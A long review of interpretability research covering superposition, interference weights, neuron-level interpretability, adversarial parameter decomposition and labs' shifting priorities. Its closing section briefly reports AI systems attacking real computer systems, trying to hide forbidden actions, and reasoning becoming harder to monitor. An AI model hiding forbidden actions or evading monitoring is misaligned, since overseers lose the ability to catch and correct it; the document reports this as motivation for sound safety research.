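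Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the problem without removing it, which seems right. "Sacramento" is good evidence that the original model responds to this direction as it would to a different US state, but it doesn't show whether the model normally gets from Dallas to Austin in one step through Texas or in a long chain like the one for Copenhagen. Tests of one feature's effect on another are even weaker evidence, because the transcoder's weights define what counts as a change in the second feature.

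Several groups have re-implemented the method on open models and reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. This makes it less likely that the findings were flukes of one transcoder, though graphs built the same way would miss the same things. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and researchers typically check a handful of its predictions in the original model and rely on the substitute model for the rest.

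## Does a neuron or connection keep the same role in every context?

An attribution graph describes a network's computation on one prompt. The weights are the same on every prompt, so if researchers could read the connections between features directly from the weights, one description would cover every context. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

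### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to represent three features. The most even arrangement is three vectors of length one, at 120 degrees to each other:

v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (−1/2, √3/2), v3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If several features are active, the layer holds the sum of their vectors. A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's own vector. Each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others, which gives these readings:

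| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later component also applies a ReLU, every reading is exact when only one feature is active, so testing the features one at a time would reveal no error. But when two features are active, each reads as 0.5, and when three are active, they cancel out and the layer looks the same as when none are.

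The arrangement still works well if the features rarely occur together. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, then when the first is active, the chance that either of the others is also active is only about 2%. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first concrete demonstration that small trained networks store features this way. A layer with hundreds of dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so each pair interferes less than in the triangle, but there are far more pairs.

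*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines polysemanticity as the observation that many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. It is easy to confuse with superposition, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere because they are perpendicular.

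### Large weights between unrelated features

Suppose one feature writes to the residual stream along direction d, and a later feature reads along direction r. The virtual weight between them is the dot product r · d, the amount by which one unit of the earlier feature directly changes the later one's input. In the triangle, a component that writes along v1 has a virtual weight of −0.5 to one that reads along v2, even if the two features are unrelated.

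*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as virtual weights that connect interpretable components but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To find such weights, the Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code. It has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream with 256 dimensions.

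This model has about 16.8 million virtual weights, one for each pair of a current token and a possible next token. But these weights all come from multiplying two matrices that contain only 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't set each weight separately. Adjusting a token's vector to improve one prediction also changes its weights to the other possible next tokens. Training corrects these side effects only if they raise the loss. If two features never occur together, the weight between them never affects the loss, however large it is.

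In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of this connection are ordinary tokens with obvious meanings, so a poor choice of features can't explain this result.

The separate paths through the model are no easier to interpret. The highest-scoring continuation is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. "E" does not come first for any of them, but it is the only continuation that scores fairly highly on all three.

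### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues decomposed the whole model into virtual weights between its tokens, positions, outputs and 4,096 features from a transcoder. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. They then scored weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output:

effectiveness = ½ · E[ Var_p(a) ]

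Here a lists the changes the weight makes to the logits, and Var_p is their variance, weighted by the model's probabilities p. The whole expression is half the quantity Gong and colleagues used to look for backup heads, and it approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight.

If a weight changes only one token's logit, by w, the variance is w²p(1 − p), where p is that token's probability. A weight that adds 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 therefore has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. One that adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

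A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, but it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the score of "utions". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

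Large virtual weights are helpful for some features and misleading for others. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text point to the tokens one would expect, but those for a feature that responds to the ends of French words point to Arabic script.

A third feature shows why even a correct weight can be hard to interpret alone. It is strongly active only on line breaks in repetitive code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Those inputs have almost no net effect, because position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancels them. Attention also carries information that the text is code, about equally at line breaks and at other whitespace. The feature responds differently to the two because of its negative weights, which someone looking only at the positive weights would miss. These are strong for other whitespace tokens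 and raise the amount of attention input needed to activate the feature.

The model had helpful and harmful weights of every size. In each of the six groups of weights that Turner and colleagues examined, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats, equivalent to lowering the correct token's probability by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats.

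Removing the interference still left a dense model, rather than the small, readable set of connections that was hoped for. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.43% of the weights, or about eight million, nearly three times as many as the original model has parameters. Even this estimate assumes that removing many weights together does no more harm than removing them separately.

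A single weight also typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average score doesn't describe its role on a particular prompt. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser model. Their transformer has no normalisation and only one layer, so its virtual weights are simpler to calculate than those of ordinary models.

### Did researchers misread the classic evidence?

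In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the usual view that superposition makes individual neurons unsuitable for study. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped establish that view as a co-author of *Zoom In*.

One of the original examples was a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example.

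InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't force an image model to combine concepts arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence about language models, or about interference between features that are each easy to interpret.

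Cammarata reports preliminary audits of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and Cammarata calls each sign a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron that did one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two poles with one job each.

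Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but someone who had labelled the neuron "detects iy" would not predict that it is active on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To predict when the neuron is active, the label has to include the later extensions too.

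### What activates a neuron and what it writes

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested these ideas in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass through the model raised the loss by 2.9%.

They also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. For example, one neuron represented Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

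AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. That is a fairly easy test, since even a vague description such as "American places" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron, so the descriptions captured much of what the rest of the model used from those activations.

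In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, which estimates how a change in the residual stream at one layer typically affects the model's output.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. Judged by its output, the neuron has the same role in both contexts, although its inputs make it appear to have two unrelated roles.

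Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure can't confirm or contradict Cammarata's 90% because it is a share of cases, not neurons. A neuron could also have two roles without ever adding both concepts at once, if it added one when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) studied the same model and Gemma-2-2B-it, and their results make neurons look less simple. Their method, ROTATE, splits neurons' weights into several directions that each strongly affect only a few tokens. ROTATE doesn't run the model, so it can find directions that rarely matter on real text. A neuron could therefore have several such directions in its weights and still add only one recognisable concept in nearly every case that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

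Evidence from image models also suggests that neurons are not the best units, even when some are readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than neurons did. AlexNet is built very differently from a transformer, so this result may not apply to current language models.

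Neurons can be useful even if they are not the best possible units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and steer models' behaviour. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

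### Compression in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects a well-trained network near its full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression more because MLP neurons far outnumber its dimensions (by 48 to one in GPT-2 small). Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

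A result from a toy model fits this view. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) studied a model that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which would have been a clear case of computation in superposition. They found that the model relied on a noisy residual stream that mixed its inputs.

If Linsefors is right, interpretable neurons don't remove the problem that Turner and colleagues found. "IN" and "utions" each have one clear meaning, and the interference between them comes from the stream that connects them. Two neurons with one role each could be connected in the same way. Evidence that individual neurons are interpretable therefore doesn't show that the connections between them are.

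One objection to Linsefors is that language models store more facts than they have neurons. In theory, an MLP can store many more facts than it has neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MLP that stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, one of GPT-2 small's MLPs, with 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights, could store about 262,000 facts.

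To store that many facts, each neuron would have to take part in many of them, but it could still play the same role each time. If 100 neurons each represent one concept, they form 161,700 combinations of three, which can identify far more facts than single neurons can. Consistent with this, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Garcia and colleagues built their MLPs directly instead of examining trained ones, so their result shows what is possible but doesn't establish how language models store facts.

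### Larger models

The sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to prevent the loss from rising by more than the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

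| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when its shared expert is included. That expert processes every token, and they had left it intact. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the required share to 12%.

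These counts measure how many neurons a model needs, not how many roles each neuron has, so they don't refute Cammarata's 90%. But they show that a complete account of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each is easy to describe. An account of a single task may need far fewer. According to inneratom-ai, earlier work at the research organisation Transluce showed that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

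The router in a mixture-of-experts model may also make neurons look more specialised. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity instead of by the router's choices, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in these models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. This doesn't make a neuron's description wrong for the intact model, where the router always does the sorting, but the description might not hold if someone changed the router. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

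### Unusual combinations

Most of this evidence comes from typical inputs, but superposition is most likely to cause errors when features that rarely occur together become active at once. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the neuron-based claims depend heavily on which texts researchers use, and suggests testing the methods on nonsense text, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. If the descriptions still predicted what neurons do on such inputs, that would be much better evidence than accuracy on ordinary text.

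Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, can have a combined effect that their separate effects don't predict. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each steered a language model towards a different task. Adding both at once steered it towards a third, unrelated task. In another experiment, a single vector steered towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it.

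Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the result doesn't show that the vectors that neurons write usually combine so strangely. But anyone who tested each vector alone at its intended strength would have concluded that it had one clear role, and would have had no reason to expect the third task.

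## Can a network be divided into parts that stay predictive whatever else is removed?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to prevent surprises like the one Hewitt got from combining two steering vectors. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits a network's weights into small parts and marks the few that the network needs at each token. It trains the parts so that removing any combination of the unmarked ones, even the most damaging, leaves the output about the same.

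### Splitting the weights

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of much simpler matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input with v and outputs u multiplied by that number. For example, if v is (1, 0), u is (0, 2) and the input is (3, 5), the dot product is 3 and the output is (0, 6). Δ is the remainder after the parts are subtracted from the original matrix, and training pushes it towards zero. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

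Many different sums give the same matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for one with four properties:

- The parts, including Δ, add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- The needed parts produce the original output whichever of the other parts are present.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Limiting parts to rank one is not enough to ensure the last property, because a single rank-one part can still serve two unrelated functions. VPD therefore adds a penalty that is larger for one part needed on half of all tokens than for two parts each needed on a quarter.

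These parts are pieces of the original weights, unlike a transcoder's features, so any selection of them can run in the original architecture, with the same neurons and attention heads.

### Why removing everything else at once is too easy

Suppose three parts add 10, −10 and 1 to an answer's score, so the total is 1. Removing only the first part changes the score to −9, and removing only the second changes it to 11. Under VPD, all three parts would therefore count as needed on this input. If a test instead removed all the supposedly unneeded parts at once, only the third would appear to matter, because removing the first two together leaves the score at 1.

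Explanations that have nothing to do with the network can also pass the easier test. Someone could invent a separate part for every training prompt, choose its weights to give the right output on that prompt, and mark it as needed only there. This lookup table would match the model perfectly on the training data when everything else is removed. It fails when the parts invented for other prompts can be switched on too, because they interfere with the output.

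The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one prompt needs parts 1 and 2 and another needs parts 2 and 3, a model with all three should handle both prompts. It may not if each explanation works only with everything else switched off.

### Random and adversarial ablation

A second network, trained alongside the parts, reads the model's activations and gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The part then runs at a strength of

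m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the part always runs at full strength. If g is 0, it can run at any strength, so the method tests partial removal as well as complete removal.

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of unneeded parts, so VPD samples them in two ways. Stochastic ablation sets the values of r at random, while adversarial ablation uses an optimiser to search for values that make the output differ as much as possible from the original model's. In both cases, VPD penalises the difference, measured by the KL divergence.

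Randomly sampling combinations of parts to remove is not enough, because it tests the average combination and can easily miss the worst one. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without an adversary, one applied afterwards could find combinations that made the output worse than random.

### A four-layer language model

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on varied text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

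The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text without Δ. For each loss, the last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
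| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

When run with only the needed parts, the model gives the right token about 20% less probability than the original does (as a geometric average). Bushnaq and colleagues say they could almost eliminate this gap by training directly to reduce it, but the parts could then close it by "cheating", as in the lookup table.

The adversary does much more damage. The average KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. If the original model were certain of a token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean the ablated model gave that token a probability of 44%, and a divergence of 25.3 would mean a probability of less than one in 90 billion. Some removals therefore stop the parts from being predictive, although finding the worst combinations takes an intensive search.

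The choice of test can change what a researcher concludes about a circuit. For example, after the prompt "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit for this prediction. Removing the circuit's parts of the second layer's attention output at the last token lowers the probability to 0.015 in the full model. In the circuit, the same removal lowers it to 0.021 if an adversary sets the strengths of the parts outside the circuit, but leaves it at about 1 if those parts are all off. A researcher who ran the circuit alone would therefore wrongly predict that this layer's attention doesn't matter.

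They also searched for a circuit using only the easier test, and found 14 parts that predicted ">" when everything else was off but failed completely against the adversary. Some of the 14 matter in the intact model. Removing two of them together lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.046. But they are a small portion of the computation. The circuit found with the adversary for the related prediction of ">" immediately after "u" has 162 parts.

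The decomposition also divides attention differently from most circuit studies, which treat each head as a unit. In the second layer, one query part and one key part are active on nearly every token, and together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. One of these heads looks like a typical previous-token head, but ablating it would remove only some of this behaviour.

### Comparison with transcoders

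Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match activations at each layer. This held for three ways of counting parts. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the transcoders, though, because VPD trains on the model's final output.

They therefore trained other transcoders on the final output as well. A "clean" transcoder receives the original model's activations, while an "error-carrying" one receives activations that already include the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the loss rises when all four MLPs are replaced. The first column gives the best transcoder figures.

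| Method | Tested as trained | Tested with the other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean transcoders | 0.18 | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Error-carrying transcoders | 0.32 | about 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders can beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but do far worse when those conditions change. The error-carrying transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original MLPs wouldn't be expected to do. VPD's consistent performance across conditions is better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than a lower loss under one set of conditions.

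VPD also did not split its parts more finely when it started with more of them. Runs that started with between half and four times the usual number of parts all ended with 6,500 to 7,000 in regular use, whereas transcoders used nearly all their available features.

The number of parts VPD finds is more stable than the parts themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for whole parts (0.01 before training) and about 0.5 for the read and write vectors separately. The feature vectors of ordinary per-layer transcoders had a similarity of 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a part's absence from one decomposition is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

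### Interactions inside the MLPs

Two parts of an MLP's input matrix can interact because their outputs are added together at the same neurons, and a neuron's response to the combined input isn't generally the sum of its responses to each input alone. A complete account of the network would have to describe these interactions as well as list the parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated the interaction between each pair of parts by multiplying how much the two write to the same neurons by how often both are needed and strongly active at the same token. They scaled the result so that a part's interaction with itself is 1. A pair scores 0 if the two parts have no neurons in common or are never needed together.

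In the first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large scores were between closely related parts or involved a few parts that interact with almost everything. The second layer had an especially large number of strong interactions, which may mean its decomposition is poor.

These scores measure the parts' opportunity to interact, not their effect on the output, so they don't show that the effects add up. The method may also favour weak interactions, since parts that interact strongly with many others are hard to remove in any combination. Still, the results give some hope of studying the interactions in small groups.

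### Editing one part by hand

The hand edit tested whether knowing what a part does lets someone predict the effect of changing it. The goal was to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by putting "o" after ":". Predicting "o" after every ":" would not work, because most colons occur outside emoticons.

In the third layer's MLP, Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that were active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else. They kept one part's read vector and changed its write vector to point opposite to the direction that raises the score of "o". Because the read vector gives a negative number at emoticons, this change raised the score of "o" there.

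The model then predicted "o" in emoticons, as intended. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the weights, to do the same thing. Adapters trained on 10 examples had a better balance between the intended effect and side effects on the 20 tokens on each side, but a worse balance for side effects on other text. Adapters trained on 947 examples had a better balance in both cases.

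Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated parts. The example shows that a part's read and write vectors can yield a correct prediction, but not how often they do.

### How strong should the adversary be?

An adversary that can remove any combination of parts may reject a correct explanation. Suppose a model contains 10,000 circuits that a prompt doesn't use, and each randomly adds either 0.001 or −0.001 to the answer's score. Their total is typically about 0.1 in either direction, too small to change the answer. If an adversary removes every circuit with a negative contribution, about 5,000 remain and together add 5. The answer may then change, even though the explanation was right to leave out all 10,000.

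To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same values of r on every prompt in a batch. The adversary can then exploit a flaw that affects many prompts, but can't easily fit the noise on a single prompt. The divergence still reached 25.3, so some of the damage probably reflects real defects in the decomposition. They expect that better methods could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

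They have no general rule for how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals someone might actually make, and on which inputs. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, needs the remaining parts to work on other subjects, but is very unlikely to happen on a combination of removals finely tuned to the noise on one unrelated prompt. This standard is sensible for a planned edit, but it gives less assurance about edits nobody had in mind when testing the decomposition.

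### Cost and scale

Decomposing the model took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many tokens as the model was trained on. Each step also included several updates to the adversary. Judging by its dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. A new model usually needs new settings, and the learning rates and the penalty on the number of needed parts take the most tuning.

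The decomposed model has only about half as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and Bushnaq and colleagues studied only a few of its behaviours closely. For a larger model, they suggest decomposing only what it uses on a chosen set of texts, which might take much less compute. They also note that their circuits are still attribution graphs, which leave out the function that connects one part to the next.

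### A model with known parts

VPD has to infer the parts of a trained model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead built a five-layer model whose neurons could serve as known parts. They trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token. Weight-sparse training, by contrast, removes connections rather than limiting how many neurons are active.

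The restriction made the neurons easier to describe. Given only a description of a neuron, a language model predicted whether the neuron was active on new text with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that kept 95% of this probability when they set all the other neurons to zero. When they removed those 11 instead, 20% of the probability remained. They then searched for circuits on 15 more prompts. For 14 of these, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons.

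Such small circuits are encouraging, but they were tested with everything else removed at once, which is the easier test. At most 40 neurons are active at any token position, so most of the neurons set to zero were already inactive. Like pruning, the search also selected for a target score, adding neurons until the circuit reached it, and it did not have to choose which attention heads to include. Removing only some of the other parts, including sets chosen to make the circuit fail, would show whether the circuits depend on errors that cancel.

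The model is also useful for checking methods meant to recover a network's parts. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's MLPs, then compared what their features write with what the real neurons write. The average cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The transcoder had the same number of units as the MLP and the same limit of eight active units, which probably helped its score, but it still recovered the known parts only approximately.

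### Laboratories' priorities

Two leading laboratories now prioritise work with nearer-term uses over full decomposition. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and where its skills give it an advantage, and it measures progress on test tasks.

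One reason is that researchers can check this kind of work on today's models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) also cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested. In that research, simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team said its main focus had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

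Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than about any method failing. Anthropic needs interpretability now to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect it. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable as a safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

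A commenter on Google DeepMind's statement objected that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses, citing Newton and Darwin. That is a good argument for funding some research without a clear application, but not for choosing full decomposition in particular.
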